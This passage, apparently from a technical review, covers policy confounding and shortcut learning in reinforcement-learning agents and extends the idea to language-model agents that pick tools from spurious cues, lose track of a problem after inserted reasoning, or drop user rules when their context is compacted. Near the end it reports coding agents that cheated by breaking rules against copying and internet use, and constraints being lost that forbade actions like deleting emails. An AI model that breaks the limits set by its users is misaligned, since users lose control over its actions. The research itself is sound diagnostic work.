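The starts were fair in that another agent had continued successfully from each of them, but the test agents had probably never been in similar states. A plot of the states that six Humanoid agents visited showed almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm. Each agent held its upper body in its own posture, so an agent starting from another's state had to correct an unfamiliar posture without falling.

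SAC's value estimates suggest that its networks didn't treat unfamiliar states like familiar ones. In Humanoid, the average estimate was about 590 on an agent's own states. On states from other SAC agents, the average was about 305 where the tested agent went on to succeed and 103 where it went on to fail. A network that had grouped the new states with familiar ones would have given both similar values. Suau and colleagues regard these failures as a simple form of policy confounding, but a lack of training explains them at least as well.

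### Larger environments in 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent test is the study that discussed Pong, in which Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games. They tested several kinds of trained agent on about 30 variations of 17 games. Most of the variations make the game easier. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, one variation stops all the cars. In Pong, one variation stops the opponent from moving while the ball travels towards the agent.

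They chose easier variations because an agent may fail a harder one for lack of skill. To check that the variations were no harder for people, they recruited 128 participants. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation of it. People adapted far better than the agents, all of which lost a significant part of their score. One agent, IMPALA, still scored above expert human level on average.

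These results are good evidence that agents in complex games rely on shortcuts, but not that the agents' own policies created those shortcuts. In Pong, the enemy's programming links its paddle to the ball. No change in the agent's behaviour would have produced an enemy that stands still, so the test also puts the agent in a situation that could not have occurred in training.

Changing only the start comes closer to the Key2Door test. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) points out that doing well from the usual start doesn't imply doing well from a broader set. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a practical way to choose such a set in BabyAI, a grid world with several rooms and written instructions. The researchers started the fine-tuned agent from 10 random positions in each room that the agent had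 reached in 100 runs before fine-tuning, which limits the test to rooms it could have visited.

Random starts in a physics simulator can be impossible or hopeless, with objects overlapping or about to fall. A designer who doesn't check for such starts could mistake a broken one for an error by the agent. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, checks its starts before evaluating any policy on them. Of 500 ordinary starts, 437 passed, and the benchmark counts only those. Some of the valid starts still led to a simulator fault within the first few steps for every policy.

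So far, policy confounding has been fully demonstrated only in small grids. Suau and colleagues identified a variable that the task requires, found that the network stopped using it as the agent's path narrowed, and showed that the agent then failed when forced off that path. They left open how common the problem is in more realistic settings, and Suau's 2025 experiments used the same three grids. The studies of Atari, Sonic and simulated robots each support part of this explanation, but none of them traces a failure to a variable that the agent once used and later dropped because of its own behaviour.

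### False grouping or too little training

An agent that fails a forced-deviation test may have grouped the new situation with a familiar one, or it may have had too little practice in the new one. Both can be true, because a network's output for a state it has never seen comes from its training on other states. A designer can still separate the main cases with a controlled version of the test.

In the T-maze, the tester can place the agent on either path after either signal, using forced moves from a normal start. An agent that has grouped histories by location makes a predictable pattern of choices:

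| Path | Signal | Correct goal | Choice of an agent that ignores the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Green | Green | Green |
| Upper | Purple | Purple | Green |
| Lower | Green | Green | Purple |
| Lower | Purple | Purple | Purple |

Such an agent is always right in the two familiar combinations and always wrong in the two unfamiliar ones. If it also fails in the familiar combinations, the forced moves are probably confusing it. If it wanders or hesitates in the unfamiliar ones, or if agents trained from different seeds fail in different ways, the cause is more likely too little training.

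The other tests help confirm the diagnosis. If the agent has falsely grouped two histories, swapping the signal at the point of failure should have almost no effect, and the value estimate should be close to the one for the familiar situation. For example, the estimate would be nearly +1 for an agent next to the green goal after a purple signal. If the agent has had too little training, the swap may well change the output, but not in the right direction.

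Testing saved copies of the network from earlier in training shows whether the agent ever made the distinction. If an early copy passes the forced test and a later one fails, as with the PPO agents, the agent learned the distinction and then lost it. If every copy fails, the designer can count how often the situation occurred in training. A count near zero means the agent had almost no chance to learn the distinction. A high count suggests that the network can't represent it or that training was too short.

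The agent's score may also drop because the task is harder from the new start. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues that agents of all kinds tend to fail where a task is more difficult, for example when a control problem starts farther from a stable state. A reference score from a planner or another agent that can handle the same start shows how much of the drop is due to difficulty. In the three grids, DQN provided the reference score.

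## Training so that needed distinctions survive

Whether an agent has lost a distinction or never had the data to learn it, its training data needs to include the missing situations. Broadening the data is usually the least work. Changing the signal that a policy learns from is usually more work, though it may involve only one setting. Adding a new objective to the network is the most work, and a designer has to check the assumptions behind every such objective about the data or the reward.

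### Keeping old experience

An off-policy agent can keep its early mistakes in a replay buffer. The DQN agents that Suau and colleagues trained kept their return on the ice with a buffer of 100,000 steps but not with one of 10,000. Buffer size also mattered in Key2Door and Diversion.

The store is a queue. Once it is full, each new step replaces the oldest one. The agents stopped exploring at step 20,000, so after step 30,000 a store of 10,000 contains nothing from the exploration phase. A store of 100,000 still holds that whole phase at step 100,000, where the published swap tests on the PPO agents end. If the DQN runs were equally long, the larger store never discarded anything. The result is good evidence for keeping everything, but not for a size of 100,000, which could be far too small in a run of several million steps. In a long run, a designer could reserve part of the store for early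 experience. Suau and colleagues suggest research into better rules for what to keep but did not test any.

This remedy isn't available to PPO, which needs data from its current policy.

### Adding random moves

Exploration can also continue after the agent has found a good route. When Suau and colleagues kept DQN's exploration rate at 0.1 instead of letting it fall to 0, the agent coped with the ice even with the small store. PPO has no fixed exploration rate, only a bonus for varied actions, so they changed the environment to replace the agent's chosen action with a random one in 20% of steps. PPO's return on the ice then held up after its policy had settled.

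Noise also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door, probably because a useful counterexample takes more mistakes there. In the T-maze, which has four possible moves, a 20% override turns the first move into its opposite in 5% of episodes, and that one mistake is enough to put the agent on the lower path after a green signal. In Key2Door, the agent has to reach the far end without the key. The 2025 version of the corridor has two actions, so with a 20% override the agent still makes its intended move 90% of the time. The shortest way to the last cell without the key takes four wrong moves in a row, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

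More noise would produce more counterexamples, but it can also change which policy is best. Suau and colleagues cite a textbook example in which the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. An agent that sometimes moves at random does better on a longer route away from the edge, so training with a lot of noise can teach a detour that the agent won't need once the noise is removed. Outside a simulator, random moves can also be dangerous.

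### Starting episodes in unusual places

If a situation is rare because it takes several mistakes to reach, a designer can start some episodes there. Suppose one Key2Door episode in ten starts in the last cell without the key. A competent agent fetches the key and comes back, so it visits that cell with the key once per episode and without the key once every ten episodes. About 9% of its visits are then without the key, compared with almost none if every episode starts in the usual place.

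Lan and colleagues tried something similar with simulated robots. During training, they restarted soft actor-critic (SAC) agents from states that the same agents had visited earlier. For each restart, they drew five candidates and picked the one with the lowest value estimate, because low estimates tended to mark states from which an agent would fail. They compared this with restarts from the runs of other, already trained agents. These are the failure rates when a Humanoid agent took over from SAC agents it had never trained with:

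| Extra starting states in training | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| From 1 other agent | 55.7% |
| From 8 other agents | 11.4% |
| From 16 other agents | 13.2% |
| The agent's own old states, picked at random | 19.7% |
| The agent's own old states, lowest estimate of five | 5.8% |

The agent's return from its normal start did not drop, and the agent needed no more training steps than ordinary SAC. Using states from only one other agent made things worse, possibly because the learner overfitted to that agent's runs. For the one-legged Hopper, however, states from 16 other agents worked better than the agent's own old states, with a failure rate of 2.6% compared with 9.8%.

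The method needs a simulator that can jump to any stored state, and Lan and colleagues tested it only with SAC, which already had fewer of these failures than PPO. To avoid hopeless starts, the method stores only states followed by comparatively high rewards over the next 50 steps. In Key2Door, this filter could discard the state the designer wants, the last cell without the key, because an agent that ignores the key earns nothing from there. Lan and colleagues note that tasks with sparse rewards may need a different score for selecting states.

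*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) presents Explore-Go, a method that needs no stored states. In each episode, a separate policy first explores for a random number of steps, ignoring reward. The agent then takes over and treats its current state as the start of the episode. It trains only on the steps that follow. Because the agent's current policy generates all of that data, the method also works with PPO.

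In the simplest test of Explore-Go, an agent has to reach the centre of a cross from the end of one arm. Each of the four training levels has its own starting arm and background colour, so on the direct routes the colour perfectly predicts the best move. An ordinary PPO agent learned all four levels but failed when the background was a new colour. With Explore-Go, the agent also trained from the other arms of each level, where the colour no longer predicted the move, and it handled the new background.

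In Four Rooms, a grid whose doorways and goals move between levels, Weltevrede and colleagues found a reason to discard the exploratory steps. When they added random transitions to DQN's replay buffer, the agent did slightly better on new levels, but its value estimates became less accurate. The target for a transition includes the estimated value of the best next action, which is a guess if the agent has never tried that action in that state. Another method, which explored throughout training, covered more state-action pairs than Explore-Go but had less accurate values and did worse on new levels. An unusual state is most useful as training data if the agent then acts sensibly from it.

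Explore-Go also improved a recurrent agent's results in the first-person game ViZDoom. All these comparisons counted the exploratory steps, so the gains did not come from extra interaction. But on-policy agents need a second network for exploration, and most of the tests involved reaching a location. A preliminary paper, *Explore-Go* (2024), reported gains in some environments but not in others, where it suggests the exploration may have been too weak to reach interesting starting points, as random noise was in Key2Door.

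Explore-Go would fail in the T-maze because it clears the agent's memory of the exploration phase when the agent takes over. The signal may have been visible only during that phase, so the agent would have no way to tell which goal was right. A designer using the method for a task like this has to keep the history.

### Training on advantages

A policy-gradient method such as PPO raises the probability of an action in proportion to some measure of how good the action was. The simplest measure is the action value, Q. Most implementations use the advantage instead, which subtracts a baseline. Suau analyses what happens when the network that supplies the baseline has already grouped states. For a grouping φ, the advantage is:

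A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(φ(s))

Here V(φ(s)) is the average action value over everything the agent does in that group of states, weighted by how often it does it. Let p be the share of those cases that consists of this particular state and action, and let Q̃ be the average action value of all the others. Then V(φ(s)) = pQ + (1 − p)Q̃, and substituting this gives Suau's theorem:

A(s, a) = (1 − p) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

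The more a state-action pair dominates its group, the smaller its advantage.

Suau calculated the numbers for the last cell of Key2Door, for an agent that groups states by location and ignores the key. Moving right from there opens the door. The action value of that move is always 1 with the key and 0 without it, but the advantages change as the policy improves:

| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
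|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 0.931 | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In the first row, moving right with the key accounts for 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 of the agent's actions in that cell. The other cases have an average value of about 0.478, so the advantage is 0.584 × 0.522, or 0.305.

An agent that trains on action values gives every routine success a weight of 1. Each success makes the policy more likely to move right in the last cell, even when the agent doesn't have the key. If the agent trains on advantages instead, the weight of a routine success falls to 0.006. A failure without the key keeps a weight of nearly 1, but late in training there are hardly any such failures in the data. The benefit at that stage therefore probably comes more from no longer weakening the distinction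 between having and lacking the key than from relearning it.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, so this effect exists only because agents learn from limited samples. Suppose an agent with the key goes left or right with equal probability, and the action values are 0.95 for left and 1 for right. If updates are weighted by action values, each move right raises the log-odds of going right by 0.5 (times the step size), and each move left lowers them by 0.475. If they are weighted by advantages, which are −0.025 for left and 0.025 for right, either move raises the log-odds by 0.0125. The average change is 0.0125 in both cases, but with action values, a few extra moves in one direction can commit the policy to that direction by chance.

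In all three grids, PPO agents trained on advantages did well both in training and when forced off their usual path, while agents trained on action values did poorly off the path. Suau found the same with REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient algorithm. In the swap tests, the advantage-trained agents kept using the signal throughout the T-maze and kept using the row in Diversion. They also kept taking varied routes through the maze, while the agents trained on action values settled on one route per signal. Broader data may therefore explain part of the advantage-trained agents' success, and the experiments don't separate this effect from that of the reweighting.

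The original PPO agents also trained on advantages, but normalised them, and Suau blames the normalisation for their failure. Normalisation subtracts the batch average from every advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a batch contained only visits to the last cell with the key, with 90% of moves going right with an advantage of 0.006 and 10% going left with an advantage of −0.044. The standard deviation is 0.015, and after normalisation a move right has a weight of about 0.33, slightly more than it had under the random policy. The effect is less clear-cut in real batches because they mix many cells. Turning normalisation off helped in Key2Door and requires changing only one setting, but the size of the updates then depends on the scale of the rewards, so the step size may need retuning.

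Larger batches are a weaker alternative for agents that train on action values, since a large batch is more likely to include both kinds of state. They helped in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-maze.

These results come from three small grids, and Suau draws no conclusion about larger tasks. The theorem also assumes that Q comes from the full state, as it does when the agent adds up the rewards it received. If a network estimates Q as well, that estimate may ignore the same variables as the baseline, and the theorem no longer holds in this form.

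### Bisimulation losses

Broader data and better weights leave the network free to drop whatever it doesn't need for its outputs. A designer can instead add a loss that acts on the internal features directly. A bisimulation loss trains the network so that the distance between two states' features matches how differently the states behave. For every action, one standard definition adds the difference in reward to the discounted distance between the next states, then takes the largest total:

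d(s, s′) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ W(next states) ]

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If each action has only one outcome, W is the distance between the two next states.

In the T-maze, the reward for entering the green goal is 2 higher after a green signal than after a purple one. Two histories that end next to that goal but began with different signals are therefore at least 2 apart. If they end k steps earlier, they are at least 2γᵏ apart, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the distance seven steps earlier is still at least 1.86. This loss therefore penalizes a network for dropping the signal halfway down the path, where neither the values nor the best actions require it.

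The guarantee depends on taking the maximum over all actions, which requires a lot of computation in large problems. Many practical versions compare only what the current policy does. In the T-maze, this brings the confounding back. Under the best policy, the agent earns the same rewards at every step whether the signal was green or purple, so the two versions of the starting cell have a distance of zero. The loss would pull their features together, even though the agent must make opposite first moves from them. Suau and colleagues warn that grouping states by their similarity under one policy may generalise poorly to other paths.

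Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give another example in which a distance of zero is misleading. In one state the policy chooses equally between actions a₀ and a₁, and in another between a₀ and a₂. In both states, a₀ gives a reward of 0 and the other action gives a reward of 1. The average reward is ½ in each state, so the policy-based distance between them is zero, although the policy acts differently in them. The researchers replace the difference between the average rewards with the average absolute difference in reward over all pairs of actions, one from each state, which is ½ here.

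The change improved returns on simulated control tasks, but it doesn't solve the T-maze problem. A deterministic policy takes one action per state, so both formulas give the same distance, which is still zero for the two starting cells.

A second weakness of these losses is that they need informative rewards. If every reward so far has been 0, the definition reduces to d = γW, and a distance of zero between all states satisfies it. The network can then map every state to the same point, which researchers call collapse. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this risk for sparse rewards and the opposite problem of distances growing without limit. One published fix limits the size of the features, rewards exploration, and trains the network to predict which action led from one state to the next.

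### Predicting something extra

An auxiliary task trains the network to predict something else from the same features, so the features have to keep whatever information that prediction requires. The choice of task determines which distinctions survive. A network that reconstructs the whole observation may use its capacity on background detail. A network that only predicts its own next features can collapse to giving every state the same features, since that makes its predictions always correct.

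Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, study a network trained to predict both its own next features and a chosen function p of the observation, such as the reward. (A JEPA, or Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts features instead of raw images.) They prove that two observations must have different features if p differs between them, either immediately or after some shared sequence of actions. The proof assumes that every action has a fixed outcome and that both predictions are perfect for all observations and actions.

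If the two observations had the same features, the network would predict the same features after every sequence of actions, and therefore the same value of p. At least one of those predictions would be wrong.

To test this, Yu and colleagues used images that contained between zero and eight objects. The two actions added or removed one object, and the reward was 1 at one particular count and 0 at all others. Although the reward has only two values, the theorem requires nine different representations, because the number of objects to add or remove before the reward appears depends on the count. These were the results for different training signals:

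| Training signal | What the features separated |
|---|---|
| Reward only | Roughly three groups of counts |
| Next features only | Nothing: all images collapsed together |
| Both | All nine counts |
| Next features and a random function of the image | Nearly every image |

With both signals, the features carried no recoverable information about the objects' shape, colour or position, none of which affects the reward. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will discard such irrelevant details. It only rules out wrong merges, and in some runs the nine clusters spread into large blobs as training continued.

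The data came from a policy that acted at random, which matters because the theorem requires correct predictions for every observation and action. If an agent only takes the direct routes through the T-maze, a network that ignores the signal can predict every reward and next location in its data. The same problem affects the most obvious fix, an extra output that must name the signal's colour at every step, because on the direct routes the network can infer the colour from the agent's location. The extra output helps only if the data include both colours at each location, for example from forced moves. With such data, it can be useful because it gives the network feedback at every step instead of only at the goal.

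### Choosing variables with causal tests

Another approach tries to work out which variables influence which others and drops the rest. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, test each pair of variables by asking whether the current value of one improves the prediction of the other's next value when the model already has the action and all other variables. They keep a link only if the improvement exceeds a threshold. The links then sort the variables into three types:

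- *Controllable* variables, which the agent's actions can change directly or indirectly.
- *Action-relevant* variables, which the agent can't change but which influence controllable ones, such as an obstacle that may block a door.
- *Action-irrelevant* variables, such as a clock on the wall, which the method drops.

The resulting models were about as accurate on unfamiliar states as on familiar ones. Models that used every variable to predict every other lost 60% to 90% of their accuracy on unfamiliar states in some of the more complex environments.

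The method doesn't use the reward to choose variables, so its grouping can serve many tasks. It would keep the key in Key2Door and the row in Diversion, both of which the agent can change, and it would drop the clock in "watch the time". But it would also drop the signal in the T-maze, because the agent can't change the signal and the signal affects only the reward, not where any move leads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't cover such tasks and give the example of a reward for opening a door only when the clock shows 1 pm.

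It also assumes that the agent sees the full state as a list of separate variables, none of them redundant. Narrow data can also mislead the test, because a variable can't improve a prediction by more than the uncertainty that remains about it once the other variables are known. In the last cell of Key2Door, the location leaves 0.45 nats of uncertainty about the key under a random policy, but only 0.02 nats when the agent takes the best action 80% of the time. The key's measured contribution to predicting the reward could then fall below the threshold, and the test would discard the key.

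*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) addresses the data problem by having the agent collect its own data. The agent maximises "empowerment", a measure of how many behaviours with distinguishable outcomes it can choose between. This favours varied behaviour and needs no reward. Under certain conditions, including full observability, the features keep everything relevant to control. Like the causal test, the objective misses signals that change only the reward, because they don't affect what the agent can control.

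A designer who already knows which input is misleading can build the agent to ignore it. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that CausalPPO, a version of PPO built to ignore spurious features, reduced the performance gap by 99.8% to 100% in three variants of a pole-balancing task. This approach suits inputs such as a clock or a background colour, but not the location in the T-maze, because the agent needs it.

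### Matching the remedy to the symptom

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An off-policy agent copes with forced deviations at first and fails later | New steps have pushed early exploration out of the store | Enlarge the store, or reserve part of it for early experience |
| A PPO agent's response to a needed variable fades while its training return stays high | Routine successes dominate the updates | Turn off advantage normalisation |
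| Random moves in training don't help | The missing situation takes several mistakes in a row to reach | Start some episodes in that situation, with the relevant history intact |
| More exploration makes the value estimates worse | Targets rely on actions the agent never tried | Let the current policy act from the unusual states, and train on what follows |
| The agent relies on a clock or a background detail | Fixed starts and predictable moves make it a substitute for something else | Remove the input |
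| All states have nearly the same features | Sparse rewards, or a feature-prediction loss with nothing to anchor it | Add a prediction target that differs between the states |
| The memory loses an early signal even though the data are varied | The network gets feedback about the signal only much later | Add an output that has to name the signal at every step |
| Every saved copy of the agent fails in a situation it rarely met | Too little training there | Collect more episodes that include it |

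## Checking language-model agents for false groupings

A language-model agent acts by writing text, some of which calls tools such as a web search or a code interpreter. At each step, it can read the text in its context window, which holds the instructions, its earlier reasoning, its tool calls and their results. In the terms used for the T-maze, the context is the history, the model is the policy, and each new piece of text is an action. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, writes this as aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ), where hₜ is the context before step t. The model groups two contexts if it gives each possible next action nearly the same probability in both.

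Training often rewards such an agent only for its final answer, and by then the model has written much of the context itself. Its early text shapes what it reads later, much as the first move in the T-maze determines every later location. Suppose a user forbids changes to a file, and the model always copies this rule into its plan. The model can then learn to follow the plan and ignore the original instruction, because doing so doesn't lower its reward. If a plan omits the rule, the agent may well change the file.

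### Searches triggered by a label

In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The 1,000 training questions were split evenly between factual questions, which typically benefit from a search, and maths problems, which typically benefit from Python. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

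In each run, the researchers added one cue to all the questions of one type. Three cues suggested searching: a made-up web-index label, a tag with the word "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others suggested code: the header of a notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and a tag with the word "code". None of the cues affects which tool a question needs.

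The test was a swap test. The trained agent received each question with and without the cue, and the researchers compared how often it used the wrong tool. These are the search rates on maths problems for agents that had seen a search cue on every factual question. DeepMath is the source of the maths problems used in training, and GSM8K is a separate set:

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
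|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

The largest increase in search rate was 39.2 percentage points. For agents trained without cues, adding a cue at test time raised the rate by at most 1.8 points, so the habit came from training.

Checking only answer scores could have missed this, because an agent can search needlessly, ignore the results and still solve the problem. On GSM8K, the agent with the 39-point increase got 83.0% right with the label and 84.4% without it. The answer-tag instruction lowered GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

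Code cues had little effect. When they appeared on factual questions, Python use changed by between −0.3 and +5.2 points, and the larger increases were about the same in agents that had never trained with the cue.

Yang and colleagues think the difference comes from what the agent had learned. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. To check whether the wording of the cues mattered instead, they swapped the pairings. Code cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on maths problems did not clearly increase needless Python use. A strong shortcut therefore seems to need both a tool the agent has learned to use well and a cue whose wording fits that tool.

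The evidence that competence matters is thin because it compares only one tool the agent learned with one it didn't. The study also used a single model, 30 training steps and one random seed per run.

The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. When 80% of the training questions with the answer-tag instruction were factual, the instruction still raised needless searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, it had no effect. One run per setting is too few to establish such a sharp cutoff, and Yang and colleagues leave open whether the cutoff holds for other cues or longer training.

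**A reward for necessary tool calls.** To remove the shortcut, the researchers changed the reward. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, received the question and each tool call, and judged whether a competent model could answer correctly without that tool. Each unnecessary call cost the agent half a point:

total reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

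With this reward, no cue raised the search rate on maths problems by more than 0.3 points. Accuracy on problems with a cue was also higher with the reward than without it in all six comparisons. However, the results for this reward cover only maths problems, where an agent that had stopped searching altogether would also have passed. They don't show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

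The agent falsely grouped labelled maths problems with factual questions. But the experimenters planted the correlation, and nothing the agent did in training could have put a search cue on a maths problem. This case is therefore closer to the CoinRun agent, whose coin was always at the end of the level during training, than to policy confounding in Suau's sense.

### Recovering from misplaced reasoning

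In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) ran a test similar to putting a maze agent on the wrong path. They cut off a model's reasoning partway through a problem it could solve, then added a short transition ("Wait. Let me think") and the first fifth of the same model's reasoning on a different problem. The model had to continue from there and still answer the original question, which remained at the top of its context.

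They tested 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The main maths comparison used 200 problems that every model had solved in eight attempts out of eight, so without the interruption recovery should have been close to 100%. It averaged 74.9%. Here are five of the models:

| Model | Average maths benchmark score | Recovery, all positions | Recovery, insertion at the very start |
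|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1% | 87.8% | 68.0% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% |

AM-Thinking-32B had the highest benchmark score of the 15 models but the second-lowest recovery rate, while Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model, almost always recovered. The average recovery rate was even lower on coding problems, at 59.1%. Results changed little when the inserted text came from other models instead of the model itself.

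Most models did worst when the insertion came before they had written anything. Models usually begin by restating the question, and Li and Goyal suspected that later reasoning depends on this restatement. When they kept the model's original first paragraph, R1-Qwen-32B's recovery from an insertion at the start rose from 21.0% to 74.5%, even though the question was already in the context and restating it added no information. This dependence can't be the whole explanation, because keeping the paragraph made several models worse when the insertion came late. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, fell from 95.5% to 66.0%.

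Policy confounding could explain this result. When a model reasons alone, its recent text is nearly always about the question it received, so it could learn to continue from that text and stop using the question. The recent text would then correspond to the location in the T-maze, and the question to the signal. This explanation is speculative. Li and Goyal did not measure whether the models used the question less as training went on, and a model could also fail because it had never been trained to return from an irrelevant passage.

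A tester could help separate these explanations by counting how many of the wrong answers are correct answers to the inserted problem. A model that has grouped the interrupted context with the inserted problem should finish that problem and give its answer.

Neither *Spurious Tool Use* nor *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* tests for policy confounding as Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek define it, because neither checks whether a model's own behaviour made a needed variable look unnecessary.

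The 15 models differ in too many ways to show what causes poor recovery, so Li and Goyal also trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to imitate correct solutions from one of three teacher models. Students of AM-Thinking-32B had significantly lower recovery than students of the other two, despite similar benchmark scores. They picked up the weakness from their teacher even though the training data contained no wrong answers.

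Li and Goyal then continued training the students of AM-Thinking-32B with GRPO. Recovery improved by 15.3% to 28.9%, closing the gap with the other teachers' students, and benchmark scores improved by 5.4% to 7.6%. They suggest that imitation trains a model only on successful reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for recovering from its own mistakes, but they did not test this explanation.

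The result is evidence against the claim that on-policy training always narrows behaviour. It is consistent with the T-maze experiments, where PPO agents also got better at handling the ice before they got worse. While a small model is still learning, its mistakes provide counterexamples, which become rare only once it has nearly mastered its task. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee good recovery, since AM-Thinking-32B had already been trained with it.

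The amount of training data also matters. Models trained on 600 to 800 selected examples varied widely in recovery from one saved copy to the next, even when their benchmark scores were similar, so choosing a copy by benchmark score alone could yield one that recovers poorly. With about 8,000 examples, the variation was minimal.

*Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) found a clearer benefit from model size when it corrupted the reasoning of 13 models in five ways. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy when the reasoning contained arithmetic errors, while larger models lost much less. Superfluous steps reduced accuracy by no more than 6%, even in the smallest models. The two studies are compatible because noticing an error within a problem is a different skill from returning to a problem after a detour into another.

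### Replacing the history with a summary

Long tasks can overflow a context window. Many agents deal with this by compaction, in which the model writes a summary of its work so far, discards the old context and continues from the summary. Compaction groups histories explicitly, even though nobody chose the groups. Any two histories that lead to the same summary become one state, and the agent can't act differently after them unless something outside the summary distinguishes them.

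Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe what happens to the agent's belief about the hidden state s. If m is the summary and h is a full history, then:

P(s | m) = Σ P(s | h) × P(h | m)

The sum runs over all histories that could have produced the summary, so the belief is an average of the beliefs that the full histories would justify, weighted by how likely each history is given the summary.

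Suppose a T-maze agent keeps only the summary "next to the green goal". As the agent settles into its usual routes, more of the histories that lead to that summary begin with a green signal. The belief that the signal was green therefore grows stronger, even though the summary hasn't changed.

The formula describes an ideal reasoner. A real model's belief may be worse, but it can't be reliably better, because a summary cannot contain more information about the hidden state than the history it came from.

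**Training better summaries.** *CompactionRL* (2026) makes summaries part of reinforcement learning. When the context is nearly full, the policy writes a summary, then continues from it and the most recent turns. *RECAP* points out that the final reward evaluates the whole attempt, so it gives only indirect feedback on each summary. The model will therefore get little training signal to keep a fact that rarely affects the outcome.

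Liu and colleagues add feedback at every summary. They ask the model how far the task has progressed and what information is still missing, then measure its uncertainty about each word of its reply. The model receives a higher reward when this uncertainty is lower, in addition to the reward for the final answer. In a question-answering test with 896,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.2% to 79.7%.

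Rewarding certainty is risky, however. When the researchers asked for the answer itself instead of the progress and the gaps, accuracy in a shorter version of the test was 78.2%, below the 80.5% from training on the final reward alone. They think this rewarded premature confidence. Policy confounding would be even harder to detect this way. In the maze, a 50:50 belief about the signal has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a 99:1 belief has only 0.06, so a summary without the signal would earn almost as much reward as one that includes it.

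In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined which facts disappear from the summaries. In one test, agents had to rebuild a command-line program without seeing its source code. The opening message set three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After the history was compacted into a summary, the agent could see a rule only if the summary repeated it.

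On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, although the prompt for the summaries explicitly asked for lasting constraints. The average number of rules omitted across all of a model's summaries varied widely, from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Task scores barely reflected this. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, performance barely changed when compaction began earlier. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but a prohibition exists only in the conversation. A recurrent memory can also lose information that the agent has no way to observe again.

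Real coding sessions showed a similar pattern. In 44 sessions with 269 user constraints, the next summary omitted 19% of the constraints. The rate was 6.2% for constraints on what to build, 35.9% for those on how to work and 36.8% for those on what to leave alone. COMPINT, an earlier benchmark that Salle and colleagues cite, found that instructions such as not deleting emails without confirmation survived compaction about 17% of the time. The benchmark used mostly open-weight models and simulated compaction by cutting histories at a fixed length.

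These numbers show that summaries merge histories with different rules, but not that the merging causes violations. The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first compaction, and an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to write that rule down.

A summary can also merge a guess with a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after compaction, an agent can't distinguish a plan the summariser made up from something the environment confirmed. Its remedy is to check each entry against the full history while that history still exists, and delete any entry the history doesn't support. This can't restore anything the summary left out.

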